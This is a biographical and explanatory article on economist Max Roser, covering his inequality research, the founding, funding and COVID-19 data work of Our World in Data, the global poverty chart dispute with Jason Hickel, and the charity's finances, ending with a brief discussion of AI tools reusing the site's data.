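# Max Roser: from research on inequality at Oxford to Our World in Data and its writing on AI

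## Education and research on inequality at Oxford

Max Roser (born 1983) is a German economist at the University of Oxford and the founder of Our World in Data, a free online publication of data and research on large global problems such as poverty, disease, war and climate change. He is Professor of Practice in Global Data Analytics at the university's Blavatnik School of Government, directs the Oxford Martin Programme on Global Development, and is co-executive director of the charity that publishes Our World in Data. Since late 2022 he has also written essays on artificial intelligence for the same general readership. His academic field is the distribution of incomes, including who gains when an economy grows and how to measure this.

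### Training at Innsbruck

Roser grew up in Kirchheimbolanden, a small town in south-western Germany, and studied in Berlin and then at the University of Innsbruck in Austria. There he earned first degrees in geoscience and philosophy, master's degrees in economics and philosophy, and, in 2011, a doctorate. His doctoral research was on the drivers of income inequality, according to *About*, the biographical page of his website. Towards the end of his studies he spent some months at a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, and then worked in Vienna with the economist Jesus Crespo Cuaresma, whose lectures he knew from Innsbruck.

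In a history of the project (Our World in Data, 2019), Roser writes that he grew up believing that war, hunger, poverty and environmental damage were all getting worse. Studying social and economic history slowly persuaded him that he was wrong on many counts. He says Crespo Cuaresma's lectures were important in changing his mind, and names Amartya Sen's *Development as Freedom* as the book that influenced him most at the time. Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, argues in it that development consists in widening what people are free to do and be, and that income is one means to this among several. Roser doesn't say which of Sen's arguments influenced him. He does describe being angry, because he had felt powerless for years over a factual mistake that existing research could have corrected.

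He wrote two papers with Crespo Cuaresma. In 2012 they estimated how much of the growth in international trade since 1945 came from new borders. When a country splits, trade between its parts becomes international even if the amount of trade stays the same. Holding the borders of 1946 fixed, they put the effect at about 1% of trade, or about 3% if trade within the colonial empires counts as domestic, so almost all of the post-war growth in trade was real.

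Roser and Crespo Cuaresma's 2016 paper took up the question of Roser's doctorate, using data on 32 developed countries over four decades. The Stolper–Samuelson theorem in trade theory predicts that when a rich country trades with poorer ones, which have plenty of low-skilled labour, the wages of its own low-skilled workers should fall relative to everyone else's. They found support for this once they looked specifically at imports from developing countries, the trade that the theory is about. Democratisation, the interaction of technology with education, and changes in the power of trade unions also affected inequality.

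### Atkinson, INET Oxford and the early posts

In early 2012 Roser moved to Oxford to work on income inequality with Tony Atkinson, a British economist who had studied inequality and poverty for several decades. Roser writes that Atkinson "took data extremely seriously" and had strong moral convictions "without ever being ideological". Atkinson also encouraged him to publish online the data he was collecting for a book.

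They worked at the Institute for New Economic Thinking at the Oxford Martin School (INET Oxford). The school is a university institute that supports research on problems of global importance that could not have gone ahead without its help. James Martin founded it in 2005 with the largest gift in the university's history, according to the school's profile of him, *Dr James Martin*. INET Oxford is one of the school's research centres and resulted from the 2008 financial crisis. When the Oxford Martin School (2012) announced the centre that April, the centre had a five-year budget of more than US$25 million, with core funding from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a New York foundation started by George Soros. INET Oxford now has over 120 affiliated scholars, from economists to ecologists.

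Roser began at INET Oxford in 2012. In early 2013 the university's Department of Economics hired him as a postdoctoral researcher, but he kept working with Atkinson, and that November his boss at INET was the econometrician David Hendry. The 2013 contract seems to have changed his employer but not where he worked. In June 2014 the Oxford Martin School's *Our World in Data* (2014) described him as a James Martin Fellow at INET, researching income inequality and inclusive growth. *Max Roser*, a profile by the Breakthrough Institute, an American research centre, gives the longer title James Martin Fellow in Economic Modelling, probably because Oxford already had an INET programme on economic modelling before the larger centre opened.

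His research in those years compared how fast average incomes grew at different points of the income distribution, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Max Roser*. He used the World Top Incomes Database, a collection of long-run series on the incomes of the rich. From 2014 to 2018 he also belonged to the core team of a programme on living standards led by the Irish economist Brian Nolan. The programme studied why economic growth was failing middle and lower income households in many rich countries, according to the Department of Social Policy and Intervention's *Employment, Equity and Growth*. Roser also published on subjects other than inequality. With Felix Pretis, for instance, he compared climate scenarios from 1992 and 2000 with what had happened since, and found that carbon emissions per unit of GDP had grown faster in the 2000s than any of the main scenarios projected.

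Roser's later honours recognised Our World in Data more than his research papers. In February 2025, the Belgian universities KU Leuven and UCLouvain jointly gave him an honorary doctorate, as one of five recipients. UCLouvain (2025) introduced him as an economist and philosopher and mentioned only Our World in Data among his works. According to Our World in Data's *Our founder, Max Roser, has received two prestigious honors* (2025), professors Sophie Bontemps and Gerard Govers had nominated him for the doctorate, and he also received a peace prize from his home district.

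### The Chartbook of Economic Inequality

With Atkinson, Salvatore Morelli and Joe Hasell, Roser compiled the *Chartbook of Economic Inequality*, a free online collection covering 25 countries, often over more than a hundred years. Each country has one chart showing several measures of income and wealth inequality side by side, which is important because different measures can lead to different conclusions. The Gini index, the most common measure, summarises a whole distribution in a single number, from zero if everyone has the same income to one if a single person has all of it. Statisticians usually calculate it from household surveys, which don't capture the very rich well. They can use tax records instead to calculate a top income share, such as the share of all income that goes to the richest 1%, but this doesn't show how income is distributed among the other 99%.

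Hasell, Morelli and Roser summarised recent trends in inequality in a 2019 book chapter. In most advanced industrial economies, inequality fell earlier in the twentieth century and has risen since the 1980s, though the timing and size of the rise varied considerably between countries. Globally, the average Gini index across countries was much the same as in about 1990, because many countries with high inequality had recently become more equal. But that average gives every country equal weight. Inequality rose substantially in China, India and the United States, whose populations are so large that the average person lived in a country with rising inequality. Citing only one of these findings would make the global trend look better or worse than the two together suggest. They also warned that in some cases top income shares look less benign than Gini figures based on surveys.

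### Why median incomes lagged behind GDP

Roser's most detailed work on living standards is *GDP per capita versus median household income*, a paper with Nolan and Stefan Thewissen, another member of Nolan's team. Economists and politicians commonly judge a country's progress by GDP per head, the value of everything the economy produces in a year divided by the population. The paper compares this measure with median household income after taxes and benefits. Half the population has a household income below the median and half has one above it. If all the gains from growth went to the top tenth, GDP per head would rise but the median would not change.

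The median in the paper also takes account of household size, since people who live together share expenses such as housing and heating. The adjusted figure, which economists call "equivalised" income, is a household's income divided by the square root of the number of people in it. Four people who live together on $80,000 a year have $20,000 a head, but their equivalised income is $80,000 divided by two, or $40,000. If they split into two couples with $40,000 per couple, income per head stays the same, but equivalised income falls to about $28,300.

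For 27 of the richer OECD countries the three economists took GDP from national accounts and household incomes from the Luxembourg Income Study, a database that puts national surveys on a common footing. They then walked from one measure to the other, changing one thing at a time and noting how much growth disappeared at each step. These are the figures for the United States from 1979 to 2013:

| Measure | Growth per year | Change from the row above (percentage points) |
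|---|---|---|
| GDP per head, using prices of domestic output | 1.60% | |
| GDP per head, using consumer prices | 1.00% | −0.60 |
| National income per head | 1.09% | +0.09 |
| Mean income per head in household surveys | 0.77% | −0.32 |
| Mean income, allowing for household size | 0.63% | −0.14 |
| Median income, allowing for household size | 0.32% | −0.31 |

Compounded over 34 years, the top row comes to growth of about 72% and the bottom row to about 11%.

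The biggest single drop comes from changing the price index. Statisticians adjust GDP for inflation with an index of the prices of what a country produces, including machinery and other investment goods, but households care about the prices of what they buy. In the United States, housing costs rose relatively quickly and the prices of investment goods slowly, so a given amount of output bought less and less of what families consume. The small gain in the next row comes from counting income that residents receive from abroad and leaving out income that flows to foreigners. The row after that switches from national accounts to surveys, which mostly leave out the retained company profits and in-kind public services that national accounts include. Only the last row, from mean to median, is inequality in the paper's sense.

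GDP per head grew faster than median income in 23 of the 27 countries. The exceptions were the Czech Republic, Estonia, Norway and Switzerland. In most countries the gap was 0.6 percentage points a year or less, compared with 1.27 in the United States. The causes also varied. In Britain, shrinking households and rising inequality each reduced median income growth by about 0.3 points a year, but consumer prices rose more slowly than output prices, which offset most of this. In France, household size contributed most to the gap and inequality contributed nothing. Shrinking households were the most consistent cause. Average household size fell in 25 of the 27 countries, and in 17 it contributed more to the gap than inequality did.

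That last result needs care because surveys tend to miss the top 1%. When the very rich pull away, the effect shows up mostly in the gap between national accounts and surveys, and hardly at all in the row for inequality. Nolan and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They also tested it and found that the gap grew faster where the top 1% increased its share. With 59 observations and about a fifth of the variation explained, they call the result indicative at best. Still, it means that part of what most people would call inequality is counted in that gap, and that the American figure of 0.31 is probably too low. The order of the steps in the calculation is also partly arbitrary, but the three tried every possible order and the results barely changed. A harder problem is that the periods differ. The Swiss data cover four years and the Icelandic data run from 2004 to 2010, which includes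 a banking collapse, so the averages across countries are less reliable than the long American, British or French series.

In *Stagnating median incomes despite economic growth* (2016), a shorter version for general readers, Roser, Thewissen and Nolan recommended that governments make median income central to their official monitoring of living standards. The recommendation shows the influence of Atkinson, who was among the economists who had proposed it a few years earlier. Roser was not a sceptic about growth, however. In a companion paper with Lane Kenworthy and Timothy Smeeding, the three found that median incomes rose more slowly where the Gini index rose, but also that economic growth was strongly associated with median income growth, even if it was not fully passed on to the median.

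### A poverty line of $30 a day

Roser has since made a similar complaint about how global poverty is measured. The usual measure is the World Bank's international poverty line, which was $2.15 a day in 2024 and has since risen to $3, adjusted for price differences between countries. The World Bank bases it on the poverty lines of very poor countries. A 2018 paper on health aid that Roser wrote with Olivier Sterck, Mthuli Ncube and Thewissen offered an early alternative. Using data on 99 countries, they estimated that a person needs at least $10.89 a day to have access to basic healthcare, several times the World Bank's line.

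In a September 2024 opinion piece for The New York Times, "We Need a New Global Measure for Poverty", Roser proposed adding a poverty line of $30 a day, much higher than the international line and roughly where rich countries set their own. He wants to keep the international line as well because it draws attention to the very poorest. Used alone, however, it leaves out billions of people who would be considered poor in any rich country. Someone whose income rises from $2 to $4 a day drops out of the official count but still lives on less than a seventh of what would count as poverty in Germany or the United States.

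## Founding Our World in Data, 2011 to 2016

Our World in Data began as a book that Roser planned in 2011 while working in Brazil. He argued for the $30 line on the website in 2021, three years before he took the idea to a newspaper.

### From a book to a website

The book was meant to survey the world's big problems, explaining how bad each one is and what researchers know about changing it. To write it, Roser started collecting datasets, charts and publications, and within a few years he had many thousands of them. In the summer of 2012, by then in Oxford, he showed an early outline to Atkinson, who supported the plan from the start.

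A typo was part of the reason Roser built a website instead of finishing his book. In Our World in Data's history of the project, Roser recalls that Atkinson had found a small mistake in a table in his own book on earnings in rich countries. Atkinson was very unhappy about it and explained how much better it would have been to publish online. An author can correct a web page, keep it up to date and reach far more readers. Later that year Roser stopped writing the book and began building the site.

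Roser had no funding and had to learn basic web programming as he went. He researched inequality during the day, worked on the website at night and on weekends, and paid for it by guiding bicycle tours in Poland, Portugal, France and elsewhere. He says he took embarrassingly long to choose a name because he had a list of 200 or 300.

Accounts differ on when the project started, mostly because they count from different events. Roser began the work in 2011. In the summer of 2013 he put a first version online, but for many months he kept it behind a password and shared it with only a few friends. It had 202 visitors in its first year. He opened the site to the public in May 2014, and over the next six months it had about 20,000 visitors a month. Oxford University Innovation's *Assisting with Max Roser's ever-changing world* gives June 2014 for the opening. Giattino (2025), in *Watch our founder,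 Max Roser, share the story*, says Roser started the project "ten years ago" as background research for a book. That is about right for the public site, but the research for the book began earlier.

### Early funding

Atkinson also suggested basing the project at the university. In November 2013 they applied to the Nuffield Foundation, a London charity that funds social research, with David Hendry as the lead applicant. The foundation turned them down half a year later, at about the time the site opened. Roser rewrote the application and resubmitted it. Just before Christmas 2014 he learned that the foundation would pay £75,883 for the year to November 2015.

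This was his first budget for staff, and it covered a part-time team. Zdenek Hynek, a web developer, built the first version of the Grapher, the software that draws the site's interactive charts. Two research assistants, Lindsay Lee and Mohamed Nagdy, joined in July 2015 to work on health and economics. At times Roser paid his colleagues with his own money. He also wrote to academics, journalists and anyone else who might be interested, and by August he had 30,000 Twitter followers, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does data show about the state of the world?* (2015).

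Our World in Data found readers more easily than funders. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Max Roser on building the world's first great source of COVID-19 data*, Roser says that foundations didn't understand why he wanted to build charting tools when he could use Excel. Such tools are also never finished, because somebody has to maintain them for as long as people use them. He had seen international organisations pay for an impressive launch and then let the result break within two years.

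By the end of 2015 the team had spent most of the grant, Lee had left for the World Health Organization and Nagdy for a bank, and the project was close to ending. James Beshara, a reader who had founded the crowdfunding platform Tilt, then started a campaign called "Save OurWorldInData.org". Within two weeks 139 readers gave $26,086. That was less than a quarter of what Nuffield had given, but readers' donations kept the site going until August 2016, when the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation awarded a one-year grant that let Roser plan more than a few months ahead for the first time.

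### The editorial idea

Roser thinks that people can follow the news closely and still be wrong about how the world is changing, because journalists report events and most improvements happen too slowly to be events. About 20 million children died every year in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with 5.9 million in 2020. Spread evenly over sixty years, that is about 235,000 fewer deaths each year than the year before, which would never have made a headline. The decline becomes visible only when someone puts decades of figures on one chart.

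Surveys suggest he is right that people miss such changes. *The Fight against Global Poverty*, by Roser and Hasell, cites a 2016 poll in 24 countries in which 87% of respondents believed that extreme poverty had risen or stayed the same over the previous twenty years, although it had fallen a great deal.

In the early years Roser mostly emphasized the good news. His blog post about the new site, *It's a cold, hard fact* (2014), calls the world "a better place" in its full title. He put the idea more carefully in Our World in Data's *The world is awful. The world is much better* (2018), whose full title adds that the world can be much better. He holds that all three statements are true at once, and that telling people only about progress is as damaging as telling them only about problems.

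His example is child mortality. In the version he revised in 2022, the latest figures are for 2020, when 4.3% of children worldwide died before they were 15. That is about 16,000 deaths on an average day, and he calls a world where this happens awful. But historians estimate that in the past around half of all children died before the end of puberty, wherever they were born. In Somalia, which had the highest rate in his data, about 14% died, so even there a child's chances of survival were far better than anywhere a few centuries ago. In the European Union the figure was 0.45%. If the rate were that low everywhere, about 5.3 million fewer children would die each year.

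The statements don't conflict because Roser compares the same 4.3% child mortality rate with different things. It is terrible compared with what anyone would accept for their own children, low compared with the historical 50%, and high compared with Europe's 0.45%. The claim that the world can be much better needs the most support, since European rates show what is possible but not that a poor country can get there soon. Roser answers that people already know how to prevent many of these deaths, and he refers readers to GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. He doesn't treat progress as automatic, and in a November 2025 article on Our World in Data he warned that the rapid fall in extreme poverty is over unless the poorest economies start to grow.

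Roser also believes that people who know about past progress will do more to continue it. He has much less evidence for this. He relies on his own early feeling of powerlessness and on reports from doctors who use the site with depressed or anxious patients. Neither shows much about what millions of other readers do after looking at a chart.

### Hickel's attack on the poverty chart

Long data series become less reliable the further back they go. Roser wants them to cover at least two centuries. In Our World in Data's *A history of global living conditions*, he argues that 30 or even 50 years are not enough, because over such a short period rich places appear to have always been rich and poor places always poor. The World Bank's survey-based estimates of global poverty begin only in 1981, so longer charts have to rely on reconstructions.

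Our World in Data's best-known chart showed the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day, the World Bank's poverty line at the time, falling from 94.4% in 1820 to 9.6% in 2015, according to the journalist Dylan Matthews (2019) in *Bill Gates tweeted out a chart and sparked a huge debate*. Gates, whose foundation was funding the site, tweeted the chart in January 2019. Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist, attacked it in the Guardian and then in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had defended it. In the letter, *A Letter to Steven Pinker (and Bill Gates, for that matter)*, Hickel (2019) calls the chart misleading and says it has "little empirical legitimacy".

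Joe Hasell and Roser replied on 5 February 2019 with an Our World in Data article about how researchers reconstruct past poverty. Phenomenal World's *GAP PROGRESSION* quotes the passage in which they set out to explain how anyone can know that the vast majority of people were extremely poor two centuries ago. Two days later, Hickel responded with *A Response to Max Roser* (2019) and asked them to take the chart down.

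The part of the chart up to 1970 came from a 2002 paper by the economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson. They combined estimates of GDP per head, population and inequality to estimate how incomes were distributed, then calculated the share of people below the poverty line. Our World in Data's *Does the impressive historical decline in poverty capture non-market transactions?* explains where GDP figures for such early years come from. For farming, historians use church and estate records to find the acreage of each crop, multiply it by the yield per acre, and value the harvest at the prices of the time. They do something similar for other trades and add up the results.

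#### The poverty line

Hickel considers $1.90 far too low. By that line about 700 million people were poor, but the UN's food agency counted 815 million who didn't get enough calories even for minimal activity, and he asks how there can be fewer poor people than hungry ones. He prefers $7.40 a day, which one researcher had proposed as the minimum for a normal life expectancy. The choice makes a large difference, as Roser and Hasell's figures for the lower line and Hickel's for the higher one show:

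| Line | Share of people below it | Number of people below it |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 a day, 1981 to 2017 | 42% to 9% | 1.9 billion to about 0.7 billion |
| $7.40 a day, 1981 to 2013 | 71% to 58% | 3.2 billion to 4.2 billion |

Both rows can be right because many people moved from below $1.90 to between the two lines, and the world's population grew by about 3 billion. Hickel says he never claimed the poor were getting poorer, only that their incomes were rising too little to lift them out of poverty.

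Roser agreed that higher poverty lines are important, in a message to Matthews that Hickel quotes in *A response to that Vox article about the global poverty debate*. But he wanted to keep the low line too. As he writes in Our World in Data's *Extreme poverty*, using only a rich country's line would count someone living on almost $30 a day and someone living on a thirtieth of that as equally poor. That is a good reason to publish several lines, but a weaker defence of the chart Hickel was complaining about, which Gates had tweeted and which used only one.

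Hickel also wanted to measure poverty by the cost of ending it as a share of the income of everyone who isn't poor. By that measure, he argued, the world was doing worse than ever, because the rich had gained so much. This argument is closer to Roser's than either of them acknowledged. Roser also calls the present awful because people could do so much better, but he bases this on the gap between the worst-off and best-off countries, while Hickel looks at the money available to end poverty.

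#### The data before 1981

Hickel objected that there is hardly any older data for the places that matter. In the historical GDP collection behind the chart, he found figures from before 1900 for only three countries in Asia and three in Latin America, and for none in Africa. He also objected to joining GDP-based estimates to household surveys as if they measured the same thing.

Roser replied that Africa had only 8% of the world's population at the time, so even if every African had been a billionaire, the global poverty rate would have been at most eight percentage points lower. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't address Asia, where most people lived.

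Branko Milanovic, an economist who has spent his career measuring global inequality, took a middle position in *Global poverty over the long-term* (2019). He calls Roser's work indispensable and blames Pinker and Gates for promoting it in too political a tone. But he describes the nineteenth-century income distributions as fragile, "to put it mildly". Bourguignon and Morrisson had so little data that they gave 37 African countries a single distribution and 45 Asian countries another. Two later papers, one of them by Milanovic, supported their results but also relied on very few sources.

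On this evidence, a figure of 94.4% for 1820 is much too precise, even if most people were very poor. Hickel pointed out that people who see such a chart on social media don't know how rough it is, unlike academics who see it in a textbook. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Roser says that researchers always want to include every caveat, and that he resists this instinct in himself to keep articles short. He also says he published weak data on mental health because leaving it out would have meant no information at all on a huge problem.

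#### Income from outside the market

A common criticism of the chart was that people in 1820 only looked poor because they used little money. A family that grows its own food may be better off than its cash income suggests. Our World in Data answers that the World Bank's surveys include the value of home-grown food and gifts, and that the historical estimates count a harvest whether or not the farmer sold it.

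Hickel accepted that national accounts include grain that people grew for themselves, but objected that they leave out things such as game and fodder from shared forests, water from communal irrigation and help from neighbours. If a colonial government encloses a forest and sells the timber, GDP rises but doesn't count the loss to the people who lived off the forest. He gave the example of British India, where grain production and exports grew while, by his count, 30 million people starved between 1876 and 1902.

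Milanovic agrees with him here, writing that GDP exaggerates the gain when people start paying for things they used to get for free, so the chart probably overstates both growth and the fall in poverty. Famine distorts the figures further, because the deaths of very poor people raise the average income of those who survive. Counting home-grown food only partly answers the objection about free goods, and nobody in the exchange estimated what the commons were worth.

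#### Later estimates

Since then Michail Moatsos, an economic historian, has tested part of the dispute. Instead of a poverty line in dollars, he used the cost of meeting basic needs at local prices. In *Global absolute poverty present and past since 1820* he estimates that 757 million people were extremely poor in 1820, about three quarters of the world's population and well below the chart's 94%. The rate stayed above half for 135 years, then halved by 2001 and halved again in the next 13 years. He also found more poverty in recent years than earlier estimates had shown. His measure therefore also shows a long fall in poverty, but a smaller one. It still needs income figures for the distant past, so it can't settle what people lost when they lost their commons.

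Our World in Data now uses Moatsos's figures for its long-run chart. The notes to its *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2025) explain that the figures before 1981 come from reconstructions of GDP and inequality and the later ones from household surveys, which is close to one of the changes Hickel had asked for. He has maintained the rest of his case, and in a 2023 journal article, *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, he and Dylan Sullivan again objected to joining the two kinds of data.

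## The charity, the team and the money behind the publication

After the Gates grant of 2016, Roser could hire a lasting team, which soon outgrew what a university department could manage. Researchers in his programme at the Oxford Martin School now contribute the research for Our World in Data. A charity, Global Change Data Lab (GCDL), owns and publishes the website and maintains its software, according to Our World in Data's *Board of Trustees*.

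### Why the developers needed a charity

Charles Godfray, the director of the Oxford Martin School, proposed the split. Roser writes in Our World in Data's history of the project that Godfray thought the developers' work should be based in a separate nonprofit that would only produce and maintain the publication. Roser said in his 80,000 Hours interview that the practical reason was pay. Oxford's pay scales suit academics and put web developers somewhere near the librarians and gardeners, so he couldn't compete with what they could earn elsewhere.

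Universities promote people for teaching and journal papers, and give very little credit for maintaining a dataset. The charity didn't solve this problem for the researchers. Roser said in 2021 that the people who joined him were, in some way, giving up on an academic career.

GCDL came into being on 13 December 2018. Its trustees are the only members of the company, work unpaid and set the pay of the two executive directors, Roser and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, neither of whom is a trustee. The first board consisted of three economists, Wendy Carlin, Stefano Caria and David Hendry, who had been Roser's boss at INET Oxford. All three have since left. Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, now chairs a board of five. The others are:

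- Rachel Glennerster, a development economist who is president of the Center for Global Development
- Andrew Dilnot, a former chair of the UK Statistics Authority
- Claire Melamed, who runs an international partnership on development data
- Michael Blastland, who created the BBC radio programme *More or Less* with Dilnot

Most of the board members have spent much of their careers on public statistics or on explaining numbers to the public, so the board's experience is now closer to the publication's work than to academic economics.

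Within weeks of founding the charity, the team moved to California for ten weeks at Y Combinator, a start-up funding and coaching programme whose earlier participants include Airbnb and Dropbox. It accepted about 200 companies that winter but only three nonprofits. Y Combinator also pledged $100,000, which got the charity started. The site had about a million visitors a month by then, but the team admitted in a post (Our World in Data, 2019) that they had concentrated on getting the research right and hoped people would find it. Readers kept asking for research that was already on the site.

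In California the team worked on search, a more consistent design, short daily updates and profiles of individual countries. Our World in Data's *Country profiles on health, Hannah Ritchie wins the Unwin Award* (2026) announced health profiles for every country, seven years after the team had put country profiles on its list.

### The main collaborators

Ortiz-Ospina, an economist who had been lecturing at the Blavatnik School, joined in early 2016. He and Roser were old friends, and Roser writes that they see the world in much the same way but have very different skills. Ortiz-Ospina was good at building an organisation, and he found funding and put the charity's many policies in place. Until 2021, the two directors did much of the accounting and legal work themselves.

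Hannah Ritchie finished her doctorate in geosciences several years early and emailed Roser in April 2017. She took charge of the site's research on energy, food, pollution and land use, and became deputy editor in 2023. Her first book, *Not the End of the World*, is about seven environmental problems and how to solve them. Her second, *Clearing the Air* (2025), draws heavily on the site's data. In 2026 she won the Unwin Award, a prize for non-fiction. Roser gave up his own book in 2012, so hers are probably the closest the project has come to the one he planned.

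Joe Hasell, who had worked on the inequality chartbook, also joined in 2017. His first project for the site was a dataset of famines over the last 150 years, and in 2018 he began leading a much larger one on deaths in war. The best existing source for earlier centuries was a spreadsheet by the political scientist Peter Brecke, with three columns for the year, the war and the number of deaths. Some of these counts include only soldiers killed in battle, while others include civilians, or people who died of the famines and epidemics that came with the war. Scholars on both sides of the debate about whether the world is becoming more peaceful have relied on these figures. In 2021, Roser hoped to publish a replacement within about a year, with a source for every number. Hasell also continued his research on poverty, and he now leads product and design.

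Saloni Dattani, who has a doctorate in psychiatric genetics, joined in February 2021 and worked on health, including the mental health data that Roser considered weak but worth publishing. She left in 2025. *Saloni Dattani*, from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, describes her as an editor and co-founder of the magazine *Works in Progress*, the host of a podcast on medical innovation, and a volunteer adviser to Coefficient Giving on clinical trials.

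Ortiz-Ospina, Ritchie and Hasell are still on the team, as is Edouard Mathieu, who runs data and research. The team grew from eight members at the start of 2020 to 30 in September 2024, but Our World in Data now lists 25. Charlie Giattino and Veronika Samborska were among those who left in 2026.

### COVID-19

Roser hesitated before taking on Covid-19, the subject that made the site famous. In mid-February 2020 nobody on the team worked on infectious diseases, because the one colleague who did had left just as the first cases appeared. He also assumed that the large newspapers were covering it adequately. He changed his mind when he saw how hard the data were to get and how journalists were using them. They reported that a town had three cases, when the important number was the growth rate. If cases double every three days, three cases become about 3,000 in a month.

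The World Health Organization (WHO) published its daily figures in a PDF. Early each morning Ritchie read them out over the phone and Roser typed them into a spreadsheet. The totals often didn't add up, and sometimes a country's total was lower than it had been the day before. The charting software couldn't show daily data, but Breck Yunits, a newly hired developer, fixed that within a day, according to Roser. For confirmed cases and deaths, the team soon switched to figures from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, whose staff collected them from national sources every morning.

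#### Testing

Confirmed case counts mean little without the number of tests, because a country that tests few people finds few cases. No global dataset of tests existed when Hasell and Ortiz-Ospina began to build one in March 2020, according to *How our team at Our World in Data became a global data source* (Mathieu, Dattani and Rodés-Guirao, 2024). Some countries counted people and others counted swabs, so a patient who gave three swabs could appear once or three times. Some countries reported only PCR tests, which detect a current infection, others reported only antibody tests, which detect a past one, and a few added the two together. The team wrote to health agencies to find out what each number meant and marked on the charts which measure each country used.

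Mathieu, a data scientist, joined that month to manage the growing dataset. He already had a full-time job, so he started this work at four every afternoon. The dataset eventually covered more than 130 countries and territories.

The team also explained basic measures that journalists were getting wrong. The case fatality rate, for example, is deaths divided by confirmed cases. People die weeks after they test positive, so early in an outbreak the rate understates the share of those patients who will die. But it also leaves out mild infections that nobody tested for, which makes the disease look deadlier than it is. The size of both errors changes as an outbreak goes on and countries test more.

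#### Vaccination

On 8 December 2020, a patient in Britain became the first person to receive a COVID-19 vaccine outside a clinical trial. Mathieu wanted to start counting vaccinations worldwide. Roser said no at first, because everyone was tired, he wanted to see his parents at Christmas, and he expected somebody else to do it. But the team had asked international health institutions, and none was planning to. Mathieu persuaded Roser by arguing that a weekly update would be enough, and began the count on his own.

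Mathieu began updating the spreadsheet more than once a week because Israel was vaccinating much faster than anywhere else and people wanted to compare countries. It became a full-time job, which he did from his flat in Paris. He wrote programs to collect figures from government websites, but many governments published theirs only in press releases or on social media, and for some countries the team had to watch the daily press conference and write the number down. By the time Mathieu, Ritchie and colleagues (2021) described the database in *Nature Human Behaviour* that May, it had become the only global source of vaccination figures. It eventually covered 210 countries and territories.

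More than 700 volunteers helped with the data, which the team kept on GitHub, a website where programmers share and correct each other's files. They pointed out new sources, translated announcements and reported errors. One of them, Lucas Rodés-Guirao, joined the staff in April 2021 and was managing all the COVID-19 data by the end of the year. Roser said that users also sent emails accusing the team of a bias against Malta if the country's figures were a few hours old on a Sunday morning.

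#### Who used the data

The WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, The New York Times, The Economist and the Financial Times relied on the vaccination figures. In 2020 Donald Trump held up one of the site's charts in the Oval Office, and Joe Biden tweeted an animated chart based on its data. Roser was scared at first that one side would use the site as a weapon, but was glad when both sides used it. By his count, monthly users rose from 2 million before the pandemic to 10 million in spring 2021.

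This is good evidence that the publication had become a standard source, but there is much less evidence of what people did differently because of it. Roser told 80,000 Hours that the team had wanted for years to evaluate its impact but had never got round to it, which he called one of its shortcomings. He was proud of Mathieu for keeping the spreadsheet, but he also thought it was wrong that the world depended on one man doing this in his flat.

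In the spring of 2020 Roser paid new colleagues out of readers' donations, which he could spend without asking anyone. Funders gave grants specifically for COVID-19 only much later. Roser had always pushed for unrestricted grants, because he thought a donor rarely knows better than the organisation what it should do next.

#### Advice to governments

In June 2020 Hasell, Mathieu, Ortiz-Ospina and Roser published recommendations on Our World in Data for governments reporting their testing data. The team expanded these into a 2024 article in The Lancet Public Health. Our World in Data's *Key lessons from our work on the COVID-19 pandemic* summarises the article as seven practices. Agencies should collect the relevant data, make them comparable, document them clearly, share them often and promptly, keep them at a stable web address, publish them in a reusable format, and license them for reuse.

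Most of these seven practices address problems that had taken up the team's time, though each sounds obvious. Data are hard to compare when one country counts swabs and another counts people, and one health ministry published its figures only as a screenshot on Facebook. Roser blamed institutions that think their job is done once the data are out "in some shape or form", even though other institutions need to use them. The team calls the practices inexpensive, and some countries followed most of them during the pandemic. In Roser's view, Britain was among the worst at publishing its data early on and among the best a year later.

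Licensing is probably the hardest of the seven, because it can involve money. In 2021 Roser gave the example of the International Energy Agency, which charged thousands of euros for full access to its energy statistics. Governments paid for most of the agency's work but expected it to earn some of its budget from sales. Because of the fees, researchers and journalists turned to free figures from the oil company BP.

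### Income, spending and readers

Global Change Data Lab's income has grown much faster than its readership. The figures for 2022 and 2025 come from the charity's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* for those years.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £1.78 million | £4.55 million |
| Readers who donated | 1,267 | 886 |
| Amount they gave | £74,636 | £277,729 |
| Page views | nearly 100 million | just over 60 million |
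| Media articles citing the site | nearly 25,000 | about 8,000 |
| Academic publications citing the site | more than 6,500 | more than 8,300 |

Most of the growth in the charity's income came before 2025. Its income had already reached £4.24 million in 2024, according to *Global Change Data Lab*, the charity's entry in the Charity Commission's register.

Page views fell by almost 40%, and the trustees don't give a reason. The drop in media articles is harder to interpret because the 2022 count came from a media-monitoring company and the trustees don't name a source for the later one. Page views also exclude people who see the charts elsewhere. In 2025 the site's charts on Wikipedia had more than 600 million views, ten times as many as the site's own pages.

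GCDL spent £3.16 million in 2025, mostly on people. Its employees, 14 on average, cost £1.37 million. It spent another £1.32 million on professional services, which probably includes pay for team members abroad who work as contractors.

The Gates Foundation is still the largest named funder. It gave £1.47 million in 2025, about a third of the charity's income, mainly for data and research on public health and development. The Wellcome Trust, a London foundation that funds health research, gave £0.47 million for work on mental health, infectious diseases and the effects of climate change. Both grants are restricted. The Wellcome grant runs through 2030, but the Gates grant runs only until early 2027. The trustees list dependence on a few donors as a risk.

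At the end of 2025 the charity had £6.55 million in savings, enough for about two years at its current rate of spending, although £1.39 million of that was Gates money for agreed work.

### AI tools as users of the data

The trustees first listed AI as a risk in their report for 2022, writing that it could change digital publishing so much that planned work might be out of date by the time the team finished it. By the time they approved the report for 2025, in June 2026, AI tools were using the site. The trustees see this as "a significant opportunity to extend our reach", because people can get the site's data through an AI tool without visiting the site. They also raise questions about attribution, accuracy and whether the organisations that produce the data can keep operating.

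Our World in Data mostly republishes other institutions' data, with credit and with notes on what the numbers mean. If a chatbot gives someone the share of people in extreme poverty without those notes, that person can't tell which poverty line it refers to or how rough the older estimates are. If the chatbot also leaves out the source, the statistical agency that produced the number gets no credit and may find it harder to show its funders that people use its work. If the agency then lost its funding, Our World in Data would lose data it depends on.

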